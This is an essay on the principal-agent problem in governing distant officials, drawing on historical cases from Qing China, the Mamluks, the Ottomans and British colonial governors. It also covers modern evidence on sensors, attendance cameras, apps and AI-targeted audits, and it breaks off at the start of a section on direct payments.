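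Weak administration therefore works as a credible promise not to confiscate, because the ruler would find the promise hard to break. For a large range of values in the model, an absolute ruler chooses not to monitor even when monitoring is free. A ruler bound by law can do better by openly paying 30 to the official and monitoring for theft.

This undermines the honesty condition, which assumes that honest officials will keep their pay. Suppose there is an even chance that the ruler will confiscate the wage premium whatever the official does, while stolen money stays hidden. The premium then has to be twice as large to keep him honest. This is still affordable at *p* = 0.9, but at low rates of detection it doubles a wage bill that was already unaffordable.

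A reform by the Yongzheng emperor (ruled 1723–1735) fits the theory. He legalised the surcharges that magistrates had been collecting and used the money for local government and for salary supplements called "silver to nourish honesty". The reform worked at first. But once the money was officially recorded, higher officials increasingly took it when funds were short, and magistrates went back to informal levies. Some magistrates even resisted higher salaries. Sng gives more weight to uneven inflation, which made the authorised rates inadequate in some places and gave magistrates a legitimate reason to exceed them, though both explanations could be true.

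Ma and Rubin's best example of the alternative is the Maritime Customs under foreign administrators in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. It had published rules, good wages and secure jobs, and neither central nor local government could seize its revenue. Corruption was relatively low and receipts grew quickly. But goods passing through a port are probably easier to check than harvests in 1,500 counties, so secure pay may not be the only reason for these results.

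The international figures also support the theory less strongly than they first appear to. Rulers whom Ma and Rubin class as absolutist collected less on average than constrained ones, but absolute power evidently did not always prevent a ruler from raising revenue. In the second half of the eighteenth century, absolutist France collected 11.4 days' wages per head, not far below the 12.6 in constrained England.

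If Ma and Rubin are even partly right, cheap monitoring might not help an absolute ruler much. He could decline to use it, as in the model. If he did use it, officials might leave, hide their wealth in forms the system could not detect, or refuse posts that made them worth robbing. He might also be unable to return to the old arrangement. Qing officials could believe the court was ignorant of their wealth because it had no practical way to trace their money. A ruler with AI could switch the monitoring off, but officials would know he could switch it on again in the next crisis.

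A planetary ruler might face less resistance from officials, since the model depends on their having somewhere better to go. If no other state could shelter them or their savings, they might accept terms that a Qing magistrate would have refused. Monitoring would then be more attractive to the ruler, though he would be no more trustworthy.

### What monitoring cannot settle

When local conditions vary, a ruler who sees a theft often won't recognise it, though the argument so far has assumed he will. The Qing court had to let magistrates add a surcharge to the official tax to cover the cost of collecting it, and the Kangxi emperor once said privately that he would consider a magistrate honest if the surcharge was no more than 10%. But collection costs differed from place to place, so the court couldn't tell from the size of the surcharge alone whether a magistrate was stealing.

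Suppose collecting taxes truly cost 5% in some counties and 20% in others. A magistrate whose costs were 8% could charge 15%, and his accounts would look like those of an honest magistrate in a county with higher costs. A perfect record of payments would show only that he had charged 15%. To know whether this was theft, the court would have to know what tax collection in his county should cost, and its best source for that was the magistrate himself.

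Comparing similar counties would leave magistrates fewer plausible excuses, and AI could make far more comparisons than a ministry of clerks. But the method fails if all the magistrates exaggerate by the same amount, or if one county really is unusual. The court could also impose a single rate everywhere, which would make overcharging easy to spot but leave honest magistrates in expensive counties short of money.

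The other difficulty is that officials have several tasks, and some are much easier to measure than others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an agent who divides limited attention among tasks and a principal who pays according to imperfect measures of the results. Paying more for one task draws attention away from the rest. The harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measurable one should be, and sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage.

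Their main example is paying teachers according to test scores. Teachers may work harder, but they may also neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to teach what the test covers. A fixed wage avoids this, provided teachers will do a reasonable job without being paid by results.

The Qing had the same problem. They judged magistrates closely on whether they sent in their taxes on time, how many civil cases were waiting and whether murders remained unsolved. A magistrate who met his tax quota promptly could overcharge peasants with little fear of being noticed. According to Sng, when the Yongzheng emperor made officials compete to report newly reclaimed farmland, they reported land that did not exist, and taxpayers had to pay tax on it.

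Olken and Pande (2012), in *Corruption in Developing Countries*, found robust evidence that corruption responds to incentives, but also that the effects of anti-corruption policies often weaken as officials find other ways to make money.

AI should be able to measure some tasks that nobody could measure before, and a government can always ignore a measure that does more harm than good. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, so that strong incentives for the measured tasks do not distort work on the others. A government could separate collecting taxes from settling disputes, for example. It would be harder to divide the work of an official who decides whether a flooded village should pay its taxes this year, because collecting the money and judging the villagers' situation are parts of the same decision.

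## How rulers tried to keep distant administrators loyal

Rulers who could not watch their officials tried to change the officials' circumstances. Most of their methods affected some part of Becker and Stigler's honesty condition. A ruler could choose people with poor alternatives to the job, move them before they had time to organise a profitable fraud, send inspectors to raise the chance of detection, or hold a bond that a dishonest official would forfeit. Education, by contrast, was meant to change what officials wanted.

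### Officials without outside ties

A noble who governed a province for a king usually had relatives, land and followers, and could use them against the king. Coser (1972), in *The Alien as a Servant of Power*, argued that rulers who wanted more freedom from nobles and bureaucrats tended to employ foreigners with no roots in the country, because such people depended totally on the ruler and could not build power of their own. His two cases are the Court Jews of Baroque Germany and the Christian converts who served the Ottoman sultans.

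Joseph Süss Oppenheimer, who managed the finances of the Duke of Württemberg, is an extreme example of this dependence. When the duke died suddenly in 1737, his opponents arrested Oppenheimer at once and hanged him the following year. Rulers also favored eunuchs because they had no children to enrich and could not found a dynasty. Eunuchs could still gain power through their access to the ruler, as those who handled documents for the Tang emperors did.

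Coser's argument is more convincing for a single foreigner than for a regiment. Mamluks were slave-soldiers whom Muslim rulers bought abroad and trained for war. Petry explains in *The Mamluk Sultanate* that the Abbasid caliphs came to rely on them in the ninth century, after the descendants of the Arab conquerors had largely assimilated into the local population. In theory, the slaves would be loyal because they owed their status to whoever had acquired them. Their patrons kept them apart from local people to prevent divided loyalties, but this isolation encouraged them to see themselves as a privileged caste, and they had most of the weapons.

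In Egypt the mamluks took over the state. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub, who was quarrelling with his relatives in Syria, imported more than 1,000 of them in the 1240s as a personal bodyguard. He died in 1249 during a French invasion, which mamluk units defeated. His son Turan Shah then prepared to replace the mamluk officers with his own men. The mamluks murdered him in 1250 and ruled Egypt and Syria until the Ottomans conquered them in 1517.

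The new rulers barred their own sons from mamluk status and paid soldiers with temporary grants of state land. In *Land, Property Rights and Institutional Durability in Medieval Egypt*, Blaydes (2018) argues that this system undermined itself. A mamluk who could pass on neither his rank nor his land had a strong incentive to move land out of the state's reach while he could, often into religious endowments that could support his family. Land surveys from the late fourteenth and late fifteenth centuries show a falling share of farmland in soldiers' grants and a rising share in endowments. Two surveys cannot show how much of this change the inheritance rule caused, and plague and disrupted trade also hurt the regime. Still, the rule lasted for over 250 years.

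The Ottomans recruited outsiders from within their own territories. Under the *devshirme*, they took boys, mostly from Christian families, converted them to Islam and trained them as soldiers and administrators. A sixteenth-century historian whom Atçıl cites wrote that the viziers and governors of his time were of Christian origin and that few born Muslims held governing posts. The training did not always erase earlier ties. Sokollu Mehmed Pasha, a *devshirme* recruit from Bosnia who became grand vizier, helped restore the Serbian patriarchate in 1557 with one of his relatives at its head.

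The Janissaries, the infantry corps that the *devshirme* originally supplied, later stopped being outsiders. They enrolled their sons, went into trade and sold their protection to townspeople. *The Janissaries* (Spyropoulos, 2025) describes a market in the certificates that entitled soldiers to pay, including certificates that had belonged to dead men. The payroll listed about 132,000 soldiers around 1779. A few years later the diplomat Baron de Tott put the number drawing pay at 400,000, of whom barely 20,000 assembled for service. His figures were probably educated guesses, but Ottoman officials made similar estimates. Another contemporary reported that even the corps' commander did not know its true size, because unit heads submitted false rolls.

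Membership in the Janissary corps came to protect people from the state. According to an edict of 1709, two peasants joined the corps illegally in Damascus, and fifteen of their relatives then refused to pay taxes, saying they were now related to Janissaries. In 1742 the grand vizier's men arrested a servant of the corps's business agent for breaking the dress rules. Janissary guards took him from them, and the vizier let the matter drop. Sultan Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826 by shelling its barracks.

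A planetary government would have no foreigners to recruit, but it could send people from one continent to govern another. The Mamluk and Janissary cases suggest that these officials' ties to one another would be a greater risk than their ties to the people they governed.

### Rotation and the rule of avoidance

Moving officials around is a milder way of cutting their local ties. Imperial China rotated its career officials every three to five years, and its rule of avoidance barred them from serving in their home areas. According to Ma's *Rock, Scissors, Paper* (2011), this left them with "no autonomous territorial or functional power base". By contrast, the Qing court left Wu Sangui and two other southern lords in place with their own armies, and they led the most dangerous revolt by the dynasty's own commanders, which began in 1673.

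The drawback was that magistrates were always fairly new to their counties. With 1,500 counties and an average term of four years, about 375 counties would get a new magistrate every year. He might not speak the local dialect, and he relied on clerks and runners who had been there much longer. Bradly Reed's *Talons and Teeth*, which draws on the archives of Ba county in Sichuan, describes the clerks and runners as the state agents who mattered most to commoners. Reed thinks that high officials and local elites exaggerated their corruption. Even so, the rule of avoidance applied only to the magistrate, not to the staff who did most of the work.

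Rotation also gives officials less reason to plan for the long term. A magistrate who expects to leave in three years gains little from a repair that will make a dyke last twenty, and if he neglects it, he will be gone when it fails.

### Shared training and belief

Chinese officials in every province had spent years studying the same Confucian texts for the examinations, so the emperor could expect them to agree on a good deal without his instructions. According to Ma, the examinations opened to most male commoners from about the eighth century. Until then, aristocratic families had dominated the court. Under the Tang, officials who reflected these families' opinion could even veto the emperor's draft edicts, a right that disappeared under the Ming.

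But officials who believe in a doctrine can also use it to judge the ruler. From 1586 the Wanli emperor wanted to make a younger son his heir, but his officials insisted for fifteen years that the eldest had to come first, and he gave way in 1601. The officials opposed him out of loyalty to the dynasty as they understood it.

The examinations also produced many more disappointed candidates than officials. Hong Xiuquan, who failed them four times, later led the Taiping rebels who took Wuchang in 1853.

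### Inspectors and secret reports

Rulers sent inspectors to check on distant administrators, but they could not watch the inspectors either. Charlemagne sent pairs of envoys called *missi dominici*, often a churchman and a lay noble, to hear complaints against local counts. According to a contemporary chronicle, in 802 he replaced poorer envoys from the palace, who might take bribes, with archbishops, dukes and other powerful men. These men were harder to bribe, but they had estates and allies to protect. Under his successors, envoys often inspected regions where they already held office.

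China had a permanent inspectorate, the censorate, whose members could impeach any official and had a duty to criticise the emperor. Court factions could also use it. In 1624 a senior censor, Yang Lian, accused the eunuch Wei Zhongxian of 24 crimes. Wei, who dominated the young emperor, had Yang arrested and tortured, and Yang died in prison in 1625. Meanwhile, censors who sided with Wei helped to impeach his other opponents.

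From the late seventeenth century, the Qing emperors let selected officials send them private "palace memorials" in addition to routine reports. The emperor read these himself, wrote comments in red ink and sent them back. Routine reports passed through several offices, where someone might warn the people named in them. An official did not know what his colleagues were writing about him in palace memorials, so it was risky to conceal something they might report.

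Colleagues give little protection against fraud when all of them are in on it. From 1774 officials in Gansu province reported droughts that had not happened and kept the relief funds. The secret lasted about seven years, and more than a hundred officials were implicated. The Qianlong emperor became suspicious in 1781, when he sent troops to put down a revolt in Gansu and their commanders mentioned heavy rain. Their reports were useful evidence because the commanders had no part in the fraud and did not know that the rain mattered.

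More reports can also make a ruler less confident. In *Uncertainty in the Empire of Routine*, the historian Maura Dykstra argues that as the Qing court demanded more paperwork, it found more irregularities and so trusted its officials less. This is plausible, but *An extended review of Maura Dykstra, Uncertainty in the Empire of Routine* questions some of the inferences the book draws from archival cases.

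### Bonds, audits and shares of the profit

Officials can frighten witnesses while in office, so the Spanish crown also examined its officials after they left. In a *residencia*, a judge invited anyone with a complaint to come forward and reviewed the official's whole term. Officials commonly had to provide guarantees in advance to cover any fines.

A guarantee of this kind can replace high pay. If an official posts a bond *B* and forfeits it when the ruler catches him stealing, Becker and Stigler's condition becomes

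*w* − *v* + *B* ≥ *b*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

Each extra unit of bond therefore reduces the required wage premium by one unit. But when detection is poor, the bond has to be very large, and few honest candidates could raise that much.

The chance of a conviction depended heavily on the judge, who was often the official's successor. He might go easy on his predecessor because he would face a *residencia* himself, or he might use the inquiry to ruin a rival. In the proceedings against Hernán Cortés, the conqueror of Mexico, the first judge died within weeks of arriving in 1526 and his replacement died the next year. A court led by one of Cortés's enemies gathered testimony against him in 1529, and the case then dragged on without a final verdict.

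Tax farming reduces a ruler's need to catch dishonest collectors. A contractor pays the ruler a fixed sum for the right to collect a tax and keeps whatever he collects above that. The ruler does not need to know what a district can pay, as long as several bidders know and compete honestly. But the contractor profits from anything extra he collects, and if his contract is short, he has little reason to leave taxpayers able to pay next year. Partly for this reason, the Ottomans introduced lifetime contracts in 1695. These gave contractors a stake in the district's future, but they also helped local notables entrench themselves, which rotation was meant to prevent.

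The English East India Company gave its servants a different kind of share by letting them trade on their own account within Asia. It paid a junior clerk as little as £5 a year and required a bond for good conduct. This made sense for a trading company that could wait more than a year for a reply from India. But after the battle of Plassey in 1757, the Company's servants had political power in Bengal, which they could use to extract gifts and force terms on merchants. Robert Clive alone received £234,000 from the new ruler of Bengal. The bonds were trivial compared with such sums. By 1772 many of the Company's servants had gone home rich, but the Company itself was close to bankruptcy. Parliament began to regulate it more closely the following year.

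In the condition, *b* had grown enormously while *w* and *B* had barely changed. A bargain that keeps officials honest may therefore stop working, even if no one alters it, because their posts have become more valuable.

### Loyalty against competence

Choosing people for loyalty often means passing over abler ones. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, explains why a ruler might do this deliberately. A good vizier can tell which threats to the ruler are serious, but the same skill helps him judge when he would gain from betrayal. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes the paper as the first model of this trade-off in autocracies.

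Suppose a plot against a ruler can succeed only if the vizier joins it, and three in ten would succeed with his help. He gets 1 for staying loyal, 2 for joining a successful plot and nothing for joining a failed one. If he cannot tell which plots would succeed, joining one gives him an expected 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, less than the 1 he gets for loyalty, so he stays loyal. If he can tell perfectly, he joins the three in ten that would succeed, and each of them overthrows the ruler.

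Most viziers would be somewhere in between. Let *q* be the probability that the vizier judges a plot correctly. When a plot looks promising to him, he gains by joining if it is more likely to succeed than fail, which requires 0.3*q* > 0.7(1 − *q*), or *q* > 0.7. In this example, a vizier who is right 80% of the time is a danger to the ruler, but one who is right 70% of the time is not. The ruler could keep even a perfect judge loyal by paying him 2, but a weak ruler may not be able to afford it. Egorov and Sonin therefore expect weak and vulnerable dictators to be especially likely to choose mediocre subordinates.

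Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, gives another explanation for the trade-off between loyalty and competence. Capable people have better prospects if the ruler falls, so they have less reason to protect him. The argument applies best to people who could help bring a ruler down, such as a general or perhaps an AI official. It gives a ruler little reason to avoid appointing a very capable hydrologist.

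Distance probably makes it harder to keep administrators loyal. A governor who can run a remote province with little help from the capital is very useful, but he may also be able to rule it independently.

### What patronage cost the British Empire

Letting a minister appoint his friends could in principle help keep distant administrators loyal, since he may know which of them he can trust. Xu (2017), in *The Costs of Patronage*, tested whether it did, using records of all 456 governors who served in 70 British colonies between 1854 and 1966. India is excluded because it had its own ministry. Governors served six-year terms and reported to the Secretary of State for the Colonies in London, who had to rely mainly on them for news of what they were doing. The Secretary of State also appointed governors at his own discretion until 1930, when the Warren Fisher reform put appointments under an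 independent board.

Xu counted a governor as connected to the minister in London if they shared ancestors, both belonged to a group such as the aristocracy, or had attended the same elite school or university. Ministers changed about every three years, so a governor could be connected to one and unconnected to the next without leaving his post. Xu could therefore compare the same governor in the same colony with and without a connection, which rules out many differences in governors' abilities and colonies' wealth as explanations for the results.

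Before 1930, governors earned 10% more when they were connected, because they got better-paid colonies. They also raised 4% less revenue a year when connected than when unconnected in the same post. *The costs of public sector patronage*, Xu's own summary of the research for Microeconomic Insights, attributes the lower revenue mainly to tax exemptions for the settler elite, and reports that investment in infrastructure and other public goods fell too. Connected governors also had more reported unrest and received fewer public honours. These gaps disappeared after the reform.

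The 4% figure measures only how a given governor behaved once he had a protector. Patronage could also put the wrong person in the job. Xu estimated this effect by using the six-year terms to predict when posts would become vacant, and so which governors would happen to be connected to the minister filling them. Each additional year under a connected appointee reduced revenue growth over the appointment by 13 percentage points.

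Xu also found that each extra year under a connected governor before 1930 was associated with tax revenue in 2010 that was lower by 0.7% of GDP. *The colonial origins of fiscal capacity* (Xu, 2019) traces the effect to the indirect taxes that these governors had controlled. I would not extrapolate this estimate far, because ten extra years would imply tax revenue lower by 7% of GDP, which is a lot to attribute to appointments made at least eighty years earlier.

 

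The study has two further limits. Revenue measures how useful a governor was to London, but colonial subjects may not have wanted him to collect more. The reform coincided with the Depression, which itself changed colonial trade and taxes, although it is not obvious why that would have affected connected and unconnected governors differently.

British ministers also had little reason to fear that their governors would seize Jamaica or Ceylon for themselves. Xu's results therefore show what patronage costs when treason is not a serious danger. A sultan in Cairo, who had to fear that his officers would murder his son, might have accepted a 4% loss of revenue in return for their loyalty.

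Where treason is unlikely, career incentives seem to work better than friendship. Queralt (2024) studied 12 British colonies in Africa between 1929 and 1969. It argues that development aid from London increased their tax collection partly because career officials who shared London's aims had replaced patronage governors. Neither this change nor the 1930 reform depended on London seeing more of what its governors did.

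## Monitoring officials with sensors, satellites and software

Unlike Charlemagne's envoys and the Qing censors, a sensor has no allies or career to protect, and it can send data every hour. If rulers failed to catch dishonest officials mainly because their inspectors were people, machines should raise *p*, the chance of detection in Becker and Stigler's condition, at little cost. Several governments have tried such monitoring since about 2000, and economists have studied some of these attempts long enough to see how the officials responded.

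### China's air pollution monitors

Chinese city leaders' careers depend partly on meeting pollution targets. Until 2012, local environmental bureaus collected the air quality readings and sent them to the central government, which did not check them. A bureau could leave out the worst hours or report a lower number. Between 2012 and 2014, the government connected the monitoring stations to a network that sends readings to the central government in real time and raises an alert when readings from neighbouring stations are inconsistent.

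*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings just before and just after automation at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported levels of PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average level after automation. Satellite measurements showed no jump, so the air had not become dirtier, and the stations kept using the same PM10 instruments. Local officials had apparently been hiding about a third of the pollution. Reported levels stayed higher for at least a year.

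The pattern across pollutants also points to deliberate under-reporting. PM10 determined a city's score on the official pollution index more than 90% of the time, so officials gained little by under-reporting other pollutants. After automation, reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and reported sulphur dioxide did not change significantly.

It is clearer that officials falsified pollution data than by how much. Greenstone and colleagues examined 74 cities individually and found clear under-reporting in 33. The average jump across all 74 was 29 micrograms, or 17 with more weight on the more precise estimates. Under-reporting was greater in poorer and more polluted cities. The share of a city's civil servants convicted of corruption did not predict its under-reporting well, which suggests that many otherwise ordinary officials falsified data because they were under pressure to meet a target.

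### How cities adapted

Some officials tampered with the instruments. In Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, and according to the news site Sixth Tone, one official had copied the key to a station without permission. *Air quality data faked; officials punished* (Hou, 2018) reports that the environment ministry punished officials in seven cities for spraying water at nine stations during a single winter. *China to get tough with environmental data manipulation* (Zou, 2018) reports that a few months later a court in Shanxi province jailed five people, including a city's former head of environmental protection, for tampering with monitors. These cases show that the cheating continued but that the central government was willing to punish it.

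A safer method was to clean the air around the monitors. *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used satellite estimates to measure pollution in places with no station. After automation, pollution within 3 kilometres of a monitor fell by 3.2% compared with unmonitored areas, but it did not fall significantly in cities as a whole. Satellites also detected less industrial activity and more humid air near the monitors. The extra humidity is consistent with cities spraying water there. The researchers found 121 government documents from 72 cities that openly set out special measures for these areas.

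This is a version of the multitask problem, in which officials put their effort into the places that Beijing measured. People living near the monitors did breathe slightly cleaner air, but the readings became a worse guide to the rest of the city. Cities that had falsified their data before automation did more of this selective cleaning afterwards.

The central government did not have enough technicians to run nearly 1,500 stations itself, so from 2016 it hired six private firms and paid them directly to keep them independent of the cities. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2025), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that city governments got round this by giving the firms other work. Their sample covers pairs of cities and firms that did business at least once between 2015 and 2018. The chance that a city gave a contract in any quarter to the firm running its monitors rose by 16.6 percentage points,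 from a base of 12.5%. The increase appeared only in cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion.

Once a city had signed such a contract, its stations reported 3.3% to 5% less pollution, while satellite estimates did not change. The city also punished fewer polluters within 15 kilometres of a monitor, relative to those further away. Satellite estimates follow ground readings only loosely, so they could have missed a small real improvement. But the drop in penalties and the difference between younger and older leaders are harder to explain innocently.

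Even a 5% distortion is small next to the 35% that automation exposed, so Beijing seems to have ended up much better informed despite the cities' response. But Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026) reports, without giving figures, that the environment minister still considers fraud by monitoring agencies a serious problem. The minister was talking about such agencies in general, not specifically about the automated air stations. The new campaign against fraud begins by asking the agencies to inspect themselves.

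### Attendance in Indian schools and clinics

Officials' attendance is even easier to measure than pollution. It is also worth measuring, since 24% of teachers were once found absent during unannounced visits to schools across India.

Seva Mandir, a charity in the Udaipur district of Rajasthan, runs village schools with one teacher each. In 2003 it gave cameras with tamper-proof clocks to 57 schools, chosen at random, while another 56 carried on as before. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. A day counted as worked only if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and showed at least eight children. Teachers with cameras earned 500 rupees a month plus 50 for each day they worked beyond the tenth, and the others earned a flat 1,000.

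Duflo, Hanna and Ryan report in *Incentives Work* (2011) that over 30 months of unannounced visits, 21% of teachers with cameras were absent, compared with 42% of those without. Rewarding attendance did not draw effort away from teaching in this case. Teachers with cameras were just as likely to be teaching when they were at school, and after a year their pupils' test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher.

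The cameras probably mattered mainly because they made it possible to pay by the day. Teachers earned an extra 50 rupees for each day they worked beyond ten in a month, so those with no chance of reaching ten gained no pay by working another day. Duflo and colleagues used such differences to estimate how teachers responded to money, and found the response large enough to explain the whole gap in attendance. J-PAL's *Encouraging Teacher Attendance through Monitoring with Cameras in Rural Udaipur, India*, a summary by the research network behind the trial, adds that supervisors had no way to excuse an absence. The scheme cost about 40% of a teacher's salary, but most of this went on film, batteries and developing photographs, so a digital version would be far cheaper.

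Seva Mandir then tried something similar with government nurses in the same district. Each nurse had to stamp a register on the clinic wall three times a day, using a locked machine that printed the time. The health authorities promised to dock the pay of nurses who missed more than half of the monitored days in a month, and to suspend those who did so again. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) reports that in clinics with a single nurse, 59% of the monitored nurses were present on monitored days during the first six months, against 30% in the comparison clinics. Over the next eight months, the figure was 43% in both groups.

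The machines still worked, but nurses could claim "exempt days" for meetings, surveys and other official duties. Only the local health administration could check these claims, and it accepted more and more of them. Even the early rise in attendance did little for patients. J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* reports that no more patients came to the clinics when nurses were there more often.

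The two schemes had the same charity, the same district and very similar technology, so their results most likely differed because Seva Mandir applied the rules itself in one and relied on the government to apply them in the other. The nature of the work may also have mattered. A teacher in a one-room school has few good reasons to be elsewhere, but nurses had to attend meetings and run immunisation drives, so any workable scheme had to allow some exemptions.

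Karnataka, a large state in southern India, tried fingerprint readers in 140 of 322 rural health centres between 2010 and 2012. Dhaliwal and Hanna (2014), in *Deal with the Devil*, found that attendance among medical staff rose by 15%, but J-PAL's *Evaluating the Karnataka Integrated Medical Information and Disease Surveillance System* reports no increase among doctors. Babies in the areas with readers were 26% less likely to weigh under 2,500 grams at birth, a surprisingly large benefit from a modest change in attendance. Some women switched from the monitored centres to larger public hospitals or private ones to give birth, and those hospitals did not check staff fingerprints.

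The readers also made staff in the monitored centres less satisfied and made it harder to recruit nurses, laboratory technicians and pharmacists. Dhaliwal and Hanna suggest that the state had implicitly agreed to tolerate absence and private practice among its rural staff because it could not afford to pay them enough to live in remote places. The Qing court's tolerance of informal levies was a similar bargain. Enforcing the official rules in such cases amounts to a pay cut, and a government that wants to keep its staff may have to give them something in return.

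According to J-PAL's *Limits of technological solutions to provider monitoring*, Karnataka had accurate, real-time attendance data but could not enforce the penalties, and it ended the programme. The state has since revived the idea several times. The news site HRKatha reports that the health minister ordered biometric attendance at more than 3,000 hospitals and offices in 2022, and that the department told staff to record their attendance and location by phone from August 2024. In February 2026 the state announced that it would use facial recognition attendance to determine doctors' pay (Annapurna, 2026, *Karnataka to link Govt doctors' salaries to facial recognition attendance*). Doctors had reportedly been registering their attendance and then leaving.

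Facial recognition might catch more of these doctors, but the original scheme did not fail for lack of data. Recording every absence changes little if nobody docks pay. In a review of earlier research, Callen et al. (2013) found that more inspections rarely reduced absence, particularly when no technology limited the inspectors' discretion. They counted the Udaipur cameras as a notable exception.

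### When closer control makes work worse

Much of what officials do requires more judgement than turning up for work, and supervision can then get in the way. In *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (2018), Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger studied about 4,700 Nigerian civil service projects, such as wells and schools, using engineers' independent assessments of how much of each project was complete. Organisations that gave their staff more autonomy completed more of their projects, while those that relied more on incentives and monitoring completed less. This is only a correlation, and an organisation whose projects are failing may well respond by watching its staff more closely.

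A field experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, gives stronger evidence. Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat worked with the provincial government and 600 officials who bought everyday supplies for public offices. Some officials got more autonomy from the auditors who had to approve their purchases, and some got performance bonuses. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021) reports that autonomy alone cut the prices officials paid by 9%, with no loss of quality, while bonuses had little effect on average.

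The effects of autonomy and bonuses depended on the auditor. Some auditors habitually delayed approvals until the end of the financial year. Autonomy saved the most money under these auditors because it let officials avoid the delays. Under auditors who approved purchases promptly, autonomy saved less and bonuses worked better. The auditors were supposed to protect the government from dishonest buyers, but they were agents too, and some cost the government more than they saved.

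Software could help here without closer monitoring of officials. A program that approved routine purchases within seconds would remove the delays and the chance to demand bribes for ending them. But it could make matters worse if the finance ministry used it to require twenty documents instead of the previous five.

### Working for the app

China has already had this problem with software meant to make officials more efficient. *Crackdown intensifies on 'formalism at fingertips'* (Cao, 2023) describes officials who had to sign in to more than ten government apps a day. They earned points by uploading photographs of themselves at work, and their rankings affected their performance reviews. *Anti-graft bodies target formalism* (Yang, 2024) reports that some village officials in one Hubei town had five government apps and 26 work chat groups on their phones.

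"Formalism" is the Communist Party's long-standing word for going through the motions. China Media Project's *Fingertip Formalism* (2024) points out that digital tools, some of which were meant to end formalism, created a new kind. One example is an app for studying Xi Jinping's thought. Users or their children soon found ways to collect the required points without studying.

China's central government now restricts how its subordinate agencies monitor officials. Lin (2026), in *Government Mobile Apps Get Standardized*, summarises rules from the State Council, the country's cabinet, that ban compulsory daily sign-ins, points rankings and the tracking of time spent online, except in fields such as security and emergency response. Li and Huang (2026) report in *政务App多头采集、过度留痕？* that a draft national standard would go further, forbidding agencies to collect unnecessary work photographs, screenshots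 or location records, or to judge officials' results simply by the pictures they upload.

The effect of these measures is hard to judge because most of the evidence comes from state media. Xinhua's *为基层减负 促实干担当* (2026), a review of two years of rules on burdens at the lowest levels of government, reports that the average township in Hainan province now fills in 26 forms a month, down from 96. People's Daily's *《整治形式主义为基层减负若干规定》实施以来* (2026), on the same rules, counts 27 cases of formalism that the central authorities publicised in nearly two years. That is very few for a country of China's size, although provinces and cities also publicised their own cases.

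People's Daily also describes a more promising approach from Zhejiang province. One large company there used to need more than ten statisticians to calculate its output from over 2,000 invoices every month, which gave people a chance to alter the figures. The province now takes the numbers directly from companies' accounting systems. This monitoring uses records that the work produces anyway, so it takes no extra time. Photographs that officials take only to prove they visited a village add to their work and show little about what they did there.

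Photographs can also be false. India's rural employment scheme required supervisors to photograph labourers at the worksite twice a day through an app. In a circular of July 2025, the Ministry of Rural Development complained that some supervisors had uploaded irrelevant pictures or photographs of other photographs, and it told local officials to check the images themselves. This checking took up labour that the app was supposed to save. Image recognition could probably spot most of these crude fakes, but image generators can produce much better ones. The Udaipur cameras were reliable partly because a village teacher in 2003 had no easy way to forge photographs on film.

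### What AI adds to an audit

So far AI seems most useful for deciding where to send human inspectors. Elliott Ash, Sergio Galletta and Tommaso Giommoni tested this on Brazilian municipalities in *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy* (2025). Brazil had used a lottery to choose which municipalities to audit, so the researchers could train a model to predict from a municipality's budget whether auditors would find corruption there. In their simulations, audits that followed the model's predictions caught almost twice as many corrupt municipalities as the same number of random audits.

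Doubling a ruler's chance of catching an official who steals, from 5% to 10%, would more than halve the wage premium needed to keep officials honest. But the simulation took past budgets as given, and mayors who learned what the model looked for could arrange their accounts to avoid detection. The model also learned from random audits, so a government would have to keep doing some to check whether the model's predictions were still right.

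China's environment ministry has used satellites and AI in a similar way against polluting companies. Caixin's *China Uses Satellites and AI to Ramp Up Pollution Crackdown* (2026) reports that the ministry made nearly 40% fewer site visits in 2025, while the share of visits that found a problem rose by 10 to 25 percentage points. These are the ministry's own figures, and their significance depends on how high that share was before. If it rose from 15% to 25%, for example, 60 visits would now find as many problems as 100 used to. Inspectors would save a lot of time, but polluters would be no more likely to be caught.

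In both examples, people still have to act on what the AI finds. A government could automate that step too, and the Udaipur cameras came close, because a formula calculated pay from the photographs. The nurses' exempt days show why automating it is harder elsewhere. Most jobs allow legitimate exceptions, and somebody has to decide which claims are genuine. An AI system could check a nurse's claim against the minutes of the meeting she said she attended, but local administrators who wanted to protect her could add her name to the minutes.

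### Who makes the centre act

Monitoring has worked best where an instrument could measure what the government wanted, officials could not easily tamper with the instrument, and someone with power over them was willing to act on the results. Better technology helps with measurement and makes tampering harder, but it does much less to make superiors willing to act. The nurses' superiors had reliable records and chose to excuse the absences, and a planetary government would have a great many superiors in the same position.

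Central authorities can also be unwilling to monitor accurately. China's central government accepted unvalidated readings for years before it automated the monitors. According to Greenstone and colleagues, part of the pressure to change came from the American embassy in Beijing, which began publishing hourly pollution readings in 2008. These were typically higher than the official figures, and people stopped trusting the government's numbers. A planetary government would have no foreign embassies on its territory, so its own citizens would have to own the instruments that could show its figures were wrong.

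## Digital identity and direct payments that bypass intermediaries

The nurses' superiors could excuse absences because the penalties had to go through them. When a government distributes money, it can bypass local officials and pay people directly. In Becker and Stigler's condition, this reduces *b*, the amount an official can steal, instead of raising the chance of catching him. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) cites case studies that put leakage, the share of public money that does not reach the people it was meant for, as high as 70% to 85%.

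### Which thefts direct payment stops

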